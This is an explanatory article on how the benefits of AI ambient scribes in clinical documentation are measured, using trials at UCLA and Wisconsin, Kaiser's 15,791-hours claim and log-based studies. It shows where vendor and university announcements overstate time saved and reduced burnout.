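# When the stated benefit of an AI tool differs from the measured one: ambient scribes and other deployments

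## What AI scribes promise and how their effects are measured

Organisations usually adopt an AI tool for its stated benefit, the improvement that vendors, buyers or researchers say it should bring. For tools that write text, this is most often time saved. Researchers have measured several of these tools in daily use, and the measured benefit does not always match the stated one. Sometimes a tool saves little or no time but changes something else, such as how tired its users feel.

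The main example is the ambient scribe, software that records a clinical visit, transcribes it and drafts the note for the clinician to edit and sign. It is called "ambient" because it works in the background while doctor and patient talk. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, lists the hoped-for benefits as less administrative time and less burnout. American clinicians work an average of 57 hours a week, seven of them on administration. By 2026, about 28 percent of those surveyed used AI for notes or billing codes, up from 21 percent in 2024.

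*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in which physicians using one scribe became less exhausted without a clear reduction in note-writing time. Physicians who received that scribe, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, cut their note-writing time by 1.7 percent relative to physicians without a scribe, a difference well within chance. Their exhaustion score fell by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4 relative to the same control group, a difference that chance does not easily explain. A second product in the trial, Nabla, reduced note-writing time by 9.5 percent. Whether DAX worked depends on which measure is used and what it records.

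### From conversation to signed note

The clinician tells the patient about the recording, obtains consent and starts the software, which may run on a smartphone. Speech recognition turns the audio into text. Another component identifies who said what (speaker diarization), attributing "no chest pain" to the patient and the advice to the doctor. A large language model then condenses the transcript into a note. Ekstrom (2026) points out in *Beyond Time Saved* that errors can occur at any of these stages and compound in the final note. The clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft, and other clinicians and billing coders then rely on it.

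AI scribes reduce typing but add other work. Someone has to check the draft for misheard words and remarks credited to the wrong person. Feldheim (2025), in *AI scribes save 15,000 hours*, reports that infrequent users at one large medical group felt that editing an AI note took longer than typing one from scratch. If the scribe does not connect to the health record, the clinician also has to copy the note across by hand, as clinicians did in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Early products could also add waiting time. *The Impact of AI Scribes on Streamlining Clinical Documentation* (Sasseville, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025), a review of eight early studies, describes a version of DAX in which the vendor's staff made the first edits, and notes delays from the vendor's release process.

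A scribe can also change a visit without saving time. Physicians interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* described looking up a patient's history or placing an order while the patient was still talking, because they no longer had to take notes. One called having a single mental task at a time "such a relief". This could plausibly explain the DAX result, since a visit can feel easier even when the time logged in the record barely changes. Interviews can't show how common this experience is.

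### What the clock counts

Most scribe studies take their times from the electronic health record's usage logs. The largest American vendor-based dataset comes from Epic, and *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, which covers 200,081 physicians, describes how Epic records time. The system counts time as active while the user types or moves the mouse, and stops counting after five seconds without either. It assigns each active period to the function in use at that moment.

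Time in notes is the active time spent on documentation. Total record time also includes all other work in the record, such as reading charts, placing orders, answering messages and scheduling. Work outside work is active time outside clinic hours, which Epic defines as running from 30 minutes before the first appointment to 30 minutes after the last. Any time on a day without appointments also counts as outside. Some studies report all three measures per eight hours of scheduled patient time, so that they can compare part-time and full-time doctors. Others report minutes per day or per appointment, and their figures are not directly comparable with the scaled ones.

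Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, followed clinicians at five American academic health systems. Before they had a scribe, the clinicians who later adopted one spent 7.4 hours in the record for every eight hours of scheduled patients, including 2.7 hours on notes. About 3.5 of the 7.4 hours fell outside clinic hours. Notes took up a little over a third of record time, so even a large percentage cut in note-writing time reduces the total by a much smaller percentage.

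The three measures can also give different results for the same tool. In the emergency department studied in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, scribe use was associated with 73 fewer seconds of on-shift note time per patient but only 57 fewer seconds in the record overall, and note time after the shift rose by nine seconds. A hospital could truthfully advertise the on-shift reduction and leave out the after-shift increase.

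Event logs leave out a good deal of the work done in electronic health records. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies based on such logs, and only eight reported checking their measures against another source. Seventeen argued that the logs undercount, for example because a person reading a chart may not click anything for a while. Logs also don't record time spent thinking. These gaps matter more than usual for scribes, because a scribe replaces typing, which logs record in full, with reading a draft, which a five-second inactivity cut-off partly discards. Logged time could therefore fall by more than the work does.

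The health record's log also captures little of the work done elsewhere. If a physician corrects a draft in the scribe's app and then pastes it into the record, the log shows little besides the pasting. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* used data from the scribe and had the reverse problem. It excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edits because the data could not show whether the clinician had accepted each note unchanged, discarded it or rewritten it later in the health record.

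Logs can also overstate work by counting idle time. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* warns that its measures did not separate active work from time when the record was merely open, as it often is while the doctor talks to the patient. The amount of idle time counted depends on the vendor. Epic allows gaps of up to five seconds between actions, while its competitor Cerner allows up to 45. Definitions of after-hours work vary even more. Rule and colleagues found seven different evening-and-night windows in use, besides the measures based on each clinician's own schedule. "Pajama time", the term that scribe publicity favours, is Epic's name for weekday time between 5:30 pm and 7 am plus weekend time outside scheduled appointments. Figures for pajama time and for work outside work therefore cover different hours.

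### Scales for exhaustion and workload

No log records how tired a doctor is, so researchers ask. Four questionnaires recur in the scribe studies.

| Scale | What it asks about | Range | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Z 2.0 | Satisfaction, stress, burnout and working conditions | 10 to 50 | Higher |
| Professional Fulfillment Index | Fulfillment, work exhaustion, disengagement from people | 0 to 4 for each part | Higher for fulfillment, lower for the other two |
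| Physician task load | Mental, physical and time demands, effort | 0 to 400 | Lower |
| NASA Task Load Index | The same four, plus performance and frustration | 0 to 100 | Lower |

The Mini-Z partly measures what a scribe is meant to improve. According to *A systematic review and meta analysis on burnout in physicians*, its questions cover whether respondents have enough time for documentation and how much record work they do at home. A physician who feels less pressed over notes will therefore score higher even if the rest of the job stays the same.

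*Burnout in Radiation Oncology Physician Workforce* describes the usual scoring of the Professional Fulfillment Index. Respondents answer sixteen items from 0 to 4, and researchers average the answers within each part. They then average exhaustion and disengagement into a burnout score and classify anyone at 1.33 or above as burned out. The UCLA trial used only the four exhaustion items. A fall of 0.32 on those items is what would result if every physician lowered one of the four answers by one step and roughly one in four lowered a second. That is a real change in how people answer, but researchers can't calculate a burnout rate from it because the cut-off also requires the disengagement items. Some papers add the answers instead of averaging them, so their burnout scale runs to 40 points.

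The two workload scales are related. NASA's index rates six dimensions from 0 to 100 and averages them, usually with weights. The physician version, described in *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load*, drops performance and frustration and adds up the other four ratings, for a maximum of 400. The 39.9-point fall among DAX users in the trial is therefore about ten points per question. Other studies changed the index in different ways. *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, for example, kept three dimensions, scored them from 0 to 20 and rescaled the result to 100. Point changes may not be comparable between scribe studies that used different versions.

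The logs and these scales cover most of what evaluators have measured. Ekstrom examined six peer-reviewed reports on scribes in real use and found that five measured efficiency systematically and five measured satisfaction. None used a validated instrument to measure how well doctors and patients communicated, and none broke down its results by patients' language or demographic group.

### Primary outcomes, proxies and uptake

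If a study takes twenty unrelated measures of a tool that has no effect, about one of them can be expected to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Trial designers guard against this by naming in advance a primary outcome, the one or few measures that will decide whether the tool worked. The other measures are secondary outcomes, which can support the main result or suggest what to test next. In the UCLA trial, the primary outcome was time in notes, on which Nabla passed and DAX did not. The questionnaires were secondary, and the researchers call for larger trials to confirm the questionnaire findings.

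This distinction is easy to miss. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a later review, has a table that lists task load and exhaustion as the trial's primary outcome. A reader relying on that table would conclude that DAX had succeeded on its main measure.

Time in notes is a proxy (trial statisticians say "surrogate"), a measure that is easy to collect and stands in for what people care about. Few hospitals want shorter note-writing for its own sake. They want doctors who have more attention for patients, or who do not quit, but the software counts minutes. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* measured documentation efficiency with a weaker proxy, words per minute of active editing, so that long documents could be compared with short ones. A scribe that inserts a long draft raises this figure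 even if the clinician spends as many minutes as before.

Uptake is the share of eligible visits in which people given the tool used it. In the UCLA trial it was about a third for each product. Intention to treat means comparing people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the tool. If a scribe cuts note time by 15 percent in the visits where it runs, and physicians turn it on in one visit out of three, an intention-to-treat comparison will show a cut of about 5 percent. A health system deciding whether to buy should use the 5 percent figure, since it will also pay for idle licences. The 15 percent figure is more relevant to a physician who intends to use the scribe all day, but it is hard to estimate fairly because physicians who use a scribe constantly differ from those who try it twice.

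Rotenstein and colleagues also describe their analysis as intention to treat, counting every clinician with access as an adopter regardless of use. Only about 32 percent of those adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits, so they regard their averages as lower bounds. Intention to treat protects less against bias here than in a randomized trial, because clinicians at four of the five sites opted in, and comparing volunteers with non-volunteers preserves whatever differences led some to volunteer.

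### Checking a headline: 15,791 hours

The best-known number in this field comes from the Permanente Medical Group, the doctors' organisation of Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. Tierney, Gayre and colleagues (2024) linked scribe use with less documentation time in a ten-week pilot. The American Medical Association described the benefit more strongly in its headline about the pilot, *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*. In 2025, Tierney's group reported a total of 15,791 hours of documentation saved over 63 weeks, from October 2023 to December 2024.

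A total like this is hard to interpret without the number of physicians and visits it covers. Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians* gives 7,260 physicians and 2,576,627 patient encounters. The 15,791 hours saved therefore come to about 22 seconds per visit. Each physician saved an average of 2.2 hours over 63 weeks, or about two minutes per week.

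The weekly figure somewhat understates the time saved by regular users of the scribe. It is an average over all 7,260 physicians, as if they had all used the tool from the first week, but many joined later or hardly used it. Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction* reports that the top third of users made 89 percent of the activations. Even if all the saved hours had gone to that third, each of them would have gained only about six minutes a week.

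The per-visit figure is more reliable because it does not depend on when users joined. Light users also lower it only slightly. High users saved about two and a half times as much time per note as the others and account for nearly all the visits, so their own average is roughly 24 seconds, assuming the total is a sum of savings over assisted visits. At that rate, a doctor who saw twenty patients a day and used the scribe for every one would save eight minutes a day. That may well be worth having, but it is far less than an hour, and 24 seconds per visit is far less than the two minutes per appointment that GAO cites from a different study.

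People also introduce errors when they cite totals, and a reader who has only the total can't detect them. Feldheim equates the 15,791 hours with 1,794 eight-hour workdays, but the division gives 1,974. Ekstrom attributes the nearly 16,000 hours to ten weeks, which was the length of the pilot. That would mean each physician saved 13 minutes a week, six times the real figure.

A checkable version of the claim would be roughly that, over 63 weeks and 2.6 million visits, physicians using the scribe spent an estimated 22 seconds less on documentation per visit than physicians not using it. The weakest part of this claim is the comparison, because the physicians most likely to take up the scribe had previously spent more time on notes per appointment and had fewer visits a day. People who start out unusually high on any measure tend to move back toward the average whatever tool they are given,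 so some of the 22 seconds may have nothing to do with the scribe. Separating out that part requires a randomly assigned control group.

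## Randomized trials of AI scribes

Random assignment spreads physicians who write long notes or like new software about evenly across groups, and a change of season affects every group alike. Few studies of ambient scribes are randomized. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review that covered clinics as well as emergency departments, included only two randomized trials among its 27 sources. Most of the randomized evidence comes from the UCLA trial and a University of Wisconsin trial, both published in *NEJM AI* on the same day in November 2025.

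### The UCLA trial

UCLA's health system set up a randomized trial to help it choose one AI scribe to roll out across its clinics in spring 2025. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*, a copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a business project whose results the team also planned to publish. The team randomized because the trial would run through December, when holidays change how clinics work.

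The preprint *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports that referrals from leaders and department-wide emails brought in 313 physicians, of whom 238, from 14 specialties, qualified. The researchers divided them equally between DAX, Nabla and a control group that wrote notes as usual. The trial ran from November 4, 2024 to January 3, 2025. The researchers used covariate-constrained randomization, in which a computer discards allocations that leave the groups unbalanced on chosen characteristics and then picks one of the remaining allocations at random. The characteristics were time in notes, burnout and clinic days per week, all from before the trial.

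The primary outcome, "time in notes", was the change in each physician's average time per note from the six months before the trial to its second month, according to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations. The researchers computed this change on the natural log scale, which measures proportional change. A physician who goes from ten minutes to nine therefore counts the same as one who goes from three minutes to 2.7. Without the log scale, the slowest writers would dominate the result.

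The team submitted this registration on December 9, five weeks after the trial began. Registering late gives weaker protection against an undisclosed change of outcome than registering beforehand. That probably matters little here, because only the second month counts toward the primary outcome, and it had barely started.

UCLA Health's press release *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians in the Nabla group went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a saving of 41 seconds. The control group, which had no scribe, went from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds, a saving of 18 seconds. Without a control group, Nabla would have appeared to save the full 41 seconds, or 15 percent. The net saving was 23 seconds for Nabla and, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*, five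 seconds for DAX.

The results for both products, each relative to the control group, were as follows. The brackets hold 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time in notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Mini-Z (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
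| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

The confidence intervals for time are symmetric around the estimates, which suggests that the reported percentages are log differences multiplied by 100. If so, the reduction with Nabla was closer to 9.1 percent, a difference too small to matter. The rounded seconds in the press release give 8.9 percent.

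The trial's evidence that Nabla saves time and DAX does not is weaker than it appears from the two p-values (0.02 and 0.66). The interval for DAX includes reductions of up to 9.4 percent, about the size of Nabla's estimated effect. In a direct comparison, Nabla users spent 7.8 percent less time than DAX users, with an interval from 15.5 percent less to 0.1 percent less (p = 0.05). That comparison is in the preprint's abstract but not in the published one.

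The two products also had similar survey results. Both scribes improved Mini-Z scores by nearly the same amount. On task load and exhaustion, DAX reached the usual threshold for statistical significance and Nabla narrowly missed it, but the estimates are close and the intervals overlap almost entirely. The preprint pooled the two groups and found improvements of 2.76 points on the Mini-Z, 35.8 on task load and 0.27 on exhaustion. Having either scribe seems to have made physicians feel somewhat better, while the evidence of saved time seems better for one of them.

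The survey results are harder to judge because the registration lists eight secondary outcomes, which makes sixteen comparisons between the two products and the control group. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.003. Based on p-values estimated from the published intervals, the Mini-Z results for both products easily meet that threshold, but DAX's results for exhaustion (p of roughly 0.008) and task load (roughly 0.015) do not. This correction is harsh when the scales overlap as much as these do. Still, only the Mini-Z results meet it, and the Mini-Z partly measures documentation itself.

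In the preprint, the researchers concluded that using either scribe "led to modest improvements" in burnout, exhaustion and task load. In the published paper, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, they called the improvements "potential" and added a call for larger trials at several centres. The numbers for each product are the same in both versions.

Physicians also rated how often the drafts contained clinically significant inaccuracies. The averages were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale, which the researchers summarise as "occasionally". According to UCLA Health, the most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns. The researchers recorded one adverse event, which was mild. The ratings rely on physicians' memory and cover only the errors they noticed, so they don't measure how many errors remained in signed notes.

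### From the average to a single assisted visit

Physicians given Nabla used it in 29.5 percent of 23,653 visits, and physicians given DAX used it in 33.5 percent of 24,696. If the whole effect came from those visits and grew in proportion to use on the log scale, the effect per assisted visit can be calculated.

Dividing each average effect by the share of visits in which the scribe was used estimates the effect per assisted visit. On the log scale, Nabla's 9.5 percent cut in time becomes about 29 percent (ln 0.905 / 0.295 = −0.338, and e^−0.338 = 0.713), and DAX's 1.7 percent cut becomes about 5 percent (ln 0.983 / 0.335 = −0.051). In seconds, Nabla's average saving of 23 becomes 78, and DAX's saving of 5 becomes 15.

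Low uptake thus explains why Nabla's average effect looks small, but not why DAX's does. Physicians used DAX slightly more often than Nabla. If DAX does save less time, the reason must be the drafts, the editing they needed, or which physicians used it for which visits. The gap may instead be due to chance. Applying the same arithmetic to the ends of the intervals gives a 6 to 47 percent cut in time per assisted visit for Nabla, and a range from a 26 percent cut to a 19 percent increase for DAX.

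The calculation depends on assumptions that the trial did not test, including that a scribe has no effect on notes written without it. The 29 percent is too high if physicians also typed their other notes faster by copying the layout of the AI drafts, and too low if learning the software slowed those notes down.

The primary outcome covers the second month, while the uptake figures appear to cover both months. Physicians may have used the scribe more once they were familiar with it. If Nabla's use in the second month was 40 percent, the reduction per assisted visit would be about 22 percent.

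The log assumption can also fail. The researchers took the log of each physician's average, and averages combine arithmetically, so it is at least as defensible to divide 9.5 by 29.5 directly, which gives 32 percent. Treating the published 9.5 as a log difference gives 28 percent. These choices change the estimate by a few points, much less than the width of the confidence interval.

The most serious limitation is that physicians chose which visits to record. They may have picked long conversations, where a draft saves the most typing, and skipped short follow-ups whose notes take a minute. The 29 percent reduction would then not hold for the other 70 percent of visits. A health system that persuaded its doctors to use Nabla for every visit could not count on cutting total note time by 29 percent.

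### How Nabla reported the trial

Nabla announced the result in *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025). Most of the facts in the announcement are accurate. It gives the 9.5 percent figure, identifies time in notes as the primary outcome, and states that only Nabla had a statistically significant effect on it. Like the paper, it describes the survey improvements as "potential". The university's release is less careful on this point, calling them modest improvements before adding that they need confirmation.

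The omissions all favour the company. The release does not mention that physicians used Nabla in fewer than three visits in ten, that the interval around 9.5 percent runs from 1.8 to 17.2, or that the direct comparison with DAX was borderline. It also leaves out the inaccuracies, the adverse event and the call for larger trials. The company calls the time saved "meaningful" but does not give it in seconds.

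Nabla also misstates the trial's size, describing more than 48,000 visits "across intervention and control arms". The two scribe groups alone had 48,349 visits, and UCLA Health puts the total, including the control group, at 72,000. Physicians actually used a scribe in about 15,250 visits, about 7,000 of them with Nabla.

The company's phrase "physicians using Nabla" is imprecise, because the 9.5 percent figure covers everyone assigned to Nabla, including those who hardly opened it. The paper's abstract also refers to "Nabla users". The university's release contains a worse error. It describes the reduction in the Nabla group as 9.5 percent larger than in the control group, but the Nabla group's reduction was 41 seconds, more than twice the control group's 18.

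### The Wisconsin trial

The UCLA trial's primary outcome was time, with exhaustion as a secondary outcome. The trial at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, had two co-primary outcomes, the fulfillment and burnout scores of the Professional Fulfillment Index. Time in notes and work outside work were among its ten secondary outcomes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Afshar and Baumann, two of the trial's researchers, describes the design and the checks behind the published figures.

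The trial covered 66 clinicians, 48 of them physicians and the rest nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All used a scribe made by Abridge, which did not fund the study. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, which sets out the protocol, explains that the health system could not practically give the scribe to everyone at once. The researchers therefore used a stepped-wedge design. Everyone began without the scribe, and three randomly chosen waves of about 22 clinicians then received it six weeks apart.

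This design allows each clinician to be compared before and after getting the scribe. In the middle of the trial, clinicians who have the scribe can also be compared with those still waiting, and only this comparison removes seasonal effects. Nobody had the scribe in the first six weeks and everybody had it in the last six, so the randomized comparison comes entirely from the twelve weeks between. The statistical model estimates the change shared by all clinicians in each period and subtracts it.

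Published descriptions differ on when the waves began. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), a summary of a talk by Afshar and Baumann, gives weeks 1, 7 and 13, while the registration, as copied by Syfrah (2024), gives weeks 7, 13 and 19. The registered schedule fits the usage data better. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians wrote 38 percent of the trial's 71,487 notes with the scribe. Under the registered schedule, clinicians had the scribe for half of all clinician-weeks, which implies that they used it for about three-quarters of the notes where they could. That is close to the median of 71 percent on the slides. The other schedule implies that they used it for about half.

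*Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Xi, 2026) reports that burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (interval 0.25 to 0.62, p < 0.001). This is equivalent to each clinician lowering four or five of their ten answers by one step. Professional fulfillment rose by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28, p = 0.04), equivalent to less than one step on one of its six questions.

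The p-value of 0.04 for fulfillment would normally count as significant, but this trial required 0.025. Testing two primary outcomes raises the chance that an ineffective tool will appear to work on at least one, so the researchers split the usual 5 percent allowance for false positives evenly between the two. Nabla's time result at UCLA would have met the stricter threshold, since its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.016.

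The burnout result is often quoted as a 20 percent reduction, but percentages suit this scale badly because its lowest value is arbitrary. The average score before the trial was 2.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a fall of 0.44 is 18 percent. If the researchers had scored the same answers from 0 to 4, as the registration specified, the average before the trial would have been 1.49 and the same fall would have been 30 percent.

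Reporting results by cut-off can similarly exaggerate a change. On the slides, the share of clinicians with high exhaustion drops from 56.1 to 35.4 percent, and the share with high fulfillment rises from 25.8 to 41.5 percent. The rise in high fulfillment amounts to ten clinicians crossing the cut-off, while the average fulfillment score barely changed.

The researchers scaled each clinician's time to an eight-hour day. On that measure, time in notes fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes (interval 10 to 33 minutes), and work outside work fell by 0.50 hours (0.09 to 0.90). Scaling can let a few days with very short schedules distort the average. For example, a clinician who has one hour of appointments and does half an hour of record work that evening counts as doing four hours per eight-hour day.

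Afshar and Baumann tested whether extreme observations drove the results by removing them. Without the top 0.5 percent, the saving in time in notes was almost unchanged at 0.34 hours, and its interval narrowed. Without the top 3 percent, the saving in work outside work fell from 0.50 hours to 0.19, with an interval from 0 to 0.38. The scribe may still have reduced work outside work, but 11 minutes a day is a better estimate than 30.

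UW Health's announcement, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, nevertheless states that the scribe cut documentation time by 30 minutes a day. The published figure for time in notes is 22 minutes. The 30-minute figure matches the after-hours result, which did not hold up in the check. In the same announcement, Joel Gordon, UW Health's chief medical information officer, calls the trial's data "indisputable".

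The Wisconsin saving of 22 minutes a day still looks much larger than what UCLA found, though the different units make the two hard to compare. The Wisconsin clinicians wrote about 45 notes a week each. If those came from three to five full days of appointments, the scribe saved 1.4 to 2.4 minutes per note, several times the 23 seconds saved with Nabla. Heavier use explains some of the gap, since the Wisconsin clinicians used the scribe about 2.4 times as often as the Nabla group, but adjusting for that would raise the 23 seconds only to about 55. The rest might come from the product, longer notes to begin with, or the scaling.

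In the Wisconsin trial, unlike the trial of DAX at UCLA, exhaustion and note time both fell, though the trial doesn't show that one caused the other. In interviews with ten of the participants after the trial, clinicians described closer attention to patients and a lighter mental load, which could reduce exhaustion even if note time didn't change.

### Smaller and later trials

*The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025) tested DAX among volunteers in community primary care and urgent care. The researchers asked 25 clinicians to use DAX with a standard note template for three months and 20 to work as usual. Because use varied widely, they afterwards divided the DAX group into low (12 clinicians), moderate (6) and high (7) users. The high users, who turned DAX on in at least 70 percent of visits, spent 1.4 minutes less on each note for visits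 about a specific problem. Their notes were also 35 percent shorter.

Both results have a p-value of 0.38, so changes at least this large would occur more than a third of the time if DAX had no effect. Sorting by use also undoes the randomization, because nobody can tell which members of the control group would have been heavy users. The researchers conclude that DAX can improve efficiency, particularly for frequent users, but their data are also compatible with no effect.

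*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, May 2026), a larger trial, randomized 160 volunteer clinicians at an academic medical centre to use two scribes, products A and B, in opposite orders. Because each clinician in this crossover trial used both products, differences between people largely cancel out. Satisfaction with workflow rose by 2.51 points on a seven-point scale with product B and by 1.91 with product A. Product B also saved 3.19 more minutes in notes per day than product A (interval 1.50 to 4.87).

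The trial is good evidence about which product clinicians preferred, but weaker evidence that scribes work, because both groups had one. Scores for personal and work-related burnout fell with both products, but these are changes from the clinicians' own starting points, and UCLA's control group shows how much can change in two months without a scribe. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the products in pajama time and report that such measures hardly changed with either. They suggest that the kind of clinician who volunteered, or the time of year, may explain this.

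Pooled results on ambient scribes remain uncertain. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* covers 13 studies of the tools, most of them not randomized. It estimates that scribes reduce documentation time by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the interval runs from a very large saving to a substantial increase. For burnout, the 95 percent prediction intervals include zero. A prediction interval estimates where the result of the next study would fall, so a hospital that buys a scribe can't rule out seeing no improvement, even if the average across past studies is favourable. The review also overstates the UCLA trial's results by reporting a significant fall in task load for both products, although the interval for Nabla includes zero.

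### Blinding, volunteers and short follow-up

Drug trials give the control group a placebo so that the effect of patients' expectations isn't mistaken for the effect of the drug. No one has a convincing placebo for an AI scribe. The UCLA registration lists the trial as single-blind, but this means only that the team did not tell physicians which of the two products they had. Physicians still knew whether they had a scribe. The Wisconsin registration lists no blinding, and Chowdhury and colleagues call their trial open-label.

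This matters most for the questionnaires. Physicians who hoped for a scribe and got one may report less exhaustion partly because they expected to. Those who hoped for one and were assigned to the control group may feel worse than if there had been no trial, which would also widen the difference between the groups. UCLA planned to give every group a scribe eventually, which may have softened the disappointment. An exhaustion difference of 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4 is small enough that these reactions could explain a good part of it.

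There is some evidence that clinicians' enthusiasm for the scribe doesn't explain all of the reported benefit. In the Wisconsin trial, the same unblinded clinicians answered questions about both burnout and fulfillment. General enthusiasm should have improved both similarly, but burnout improved three times as much. However, fulfillment depends on more than paperwork, so even enthusiasts may not have expected a scribe to change it. A trial comparing a scribe with another welcome form of help, such as extra staff time for the inbox, would be a better test.

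Physicians' hopes are less likely to affect logs, though physicians who know that their note times are under study may hurry. A larger concern is that logs record reading less fully than typing. Randomization balances the people in each group, but it can't correct an undercount that affects only the group with the scribe. Some of Nabla's 23 seconds could be unlogged reading time.

Volunteering limits who a trial's results apply to, though it does not bias the comparison within the trial, because the control group volunteered too. The Wisconsin trial required willingness to use the technology, an Apple device and at least 20 patient visits a week, and it excluded anyone who would not give up an existing human scribe. Its clinicians used the tool in most of their visits, compared with about a third at UCLA. A hospital that gives everyone a licence should expect use closer to UCLA's figure or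 lower, and a smaller average effect on any measure.

How much volunteers gain each time they use the scribe is less clear. They may have the worst paperwork and so the most to save, or they may be keen on technology and already quick with templates and dictation. In Wisconsin, 85 percent had been using templates and 59 percent a speech-recognition product, which leaves less typing for a scribe to replace.

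Short trials can understate or overstate a scribe's benefit. UCLA's primary outcome covers one month of use after one month of practice. Physicians who were still learning to edit drafts quickly would save more time later, so the log results may be too low. Relief at a new tool tends to fade, so the survey results may be too high. Afshar and Baumann found no change over time in the effect on burnout and fulfillment, but only the first wave had the scribe for as long as 18 weeks, and the last wave had it for six. No trial has run long enough to show whether fewer doctors quit or cut their hours, which hospitals hope lower burnout will bring.

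Vendors can also update a scribe without notice, as Afshar and Baumann point out, so the product in week 15 of a trial may not be the one from week 2. Their team monitored for such changes. The UCLA and Wisconsin trials both ended by March 2025, so a hospital choosing a scribe in late 2026 will be buying later versions that neither trial tested.

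## What software logs and direct observation show about time

Most health systems introduce scribes without randomizing clinicians, so researchers either use health record logs to compare clinicians who took a scribe with colleagues who did not, or sit in the consulting room and time the work. The largest comparison so far, published by Rotenstein and colleagues in *JAMA* in April 2026, pooled data on 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems that began introducing scribes in June 2023. Of those clinicians, 1,809 received a scribe.

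### How difference-in-differences works

From the start, the adopters spent more time on documentation and saw more patients than their colleagues. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by comparing how much each group changed over the same period.

In the unadjusted averages, adopters spent 2.68 hours on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patients before the rollout and 2.57 hours afterwards, a fall of 6.6 minutes. Non-adopters went from 2.55 hours to 2.66, a rise of 6.6 minutes. If the adopters' documentation time would otherwise have grown as their colleagues' did, the scribe saved 13.2 minutes. A hospital that looked only at its adopters would have found only half that saving. In the UCLA trial, the control group, which had no scribe, got faster at writing notes, so it is hard to guess in advance whether leaving out the comparison group will make a tool look better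 or worse.

The published estimate of 16.0 minutes differs from the difference in raw averages because it comes from a regression. The regression gives each clinician a separate baseline, which removes the effect of anything constant about that person, and adjusts for each calendar month, which removes the effect of anything that changes for everyone at once. It also adjusts for the number of visits and starts each clinician's "after" period on the date they received access to the scribe. The raw averages use a single start date for each organisation, so the adopters' "after" figures include months when many of them did not yet have access.

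The comparison depends on an assumption called parallel trends, which is that adopters and non-adopters would have changed by the same amount without the scribe. Nobody can observe this directly, but Rotenstein and colleagues checked whether the two groups were already drifting apart in the year before adoption. For most of those months, the confidence interval for the gap included zero, which is reassuring but not conclusive. The method would still mislead if clinicians tended to sign up during an unusually bad stretch of paperwork, because their note time would have fallen afterwards anyway.

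Because start dates were staggered, an ordinary regression uses clinicians who adopted early as a comparison group for those who adopted later, which distorts the result if the scribe's effect grows with practice. The researchers repeated the analysis with the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator, which is designed for staggered rollouts. The results were similar, except that work outside work now also fell.

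### Results at the five centres

The main results appear below, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. All the times are minutes per eight hours of scheduled patients.

| Outcome | All adopters (1,809) | Used the scribe in at least half of visits (577) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | −16.0 (−18.3 to −13.7) | −27.3 (−31.6 to −23.1) |
| Total record time | −13.4 (−17.7 to −9.1) | −21.3 (−28.7 to −13.9) |
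| Work outside work | −3.1 (−6.8 to +0.5) | −5.5 (−12.0 to +0.9) |
| Visits per week | +0.49 (+0.17 to +0.81) | +1.02 (+0.48 to +1.57) |

Documentation time fell by 10.0 percent and total record time by 3.0 percent, relative to the adopters' starting point. The paper's discussion also gives 11.7 and 3.3 percent without explaining the difference, but only the first pair follows from the published minutes.

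Heavy users saved 27 minutes of documentation time, while the other adopters saved 9.8. Lighter users might not save as much by using the scribe more. Heavy users had longer documentation times to begin with and saw more patients, and they may have kept using the scribe because it suited their kind of visit.

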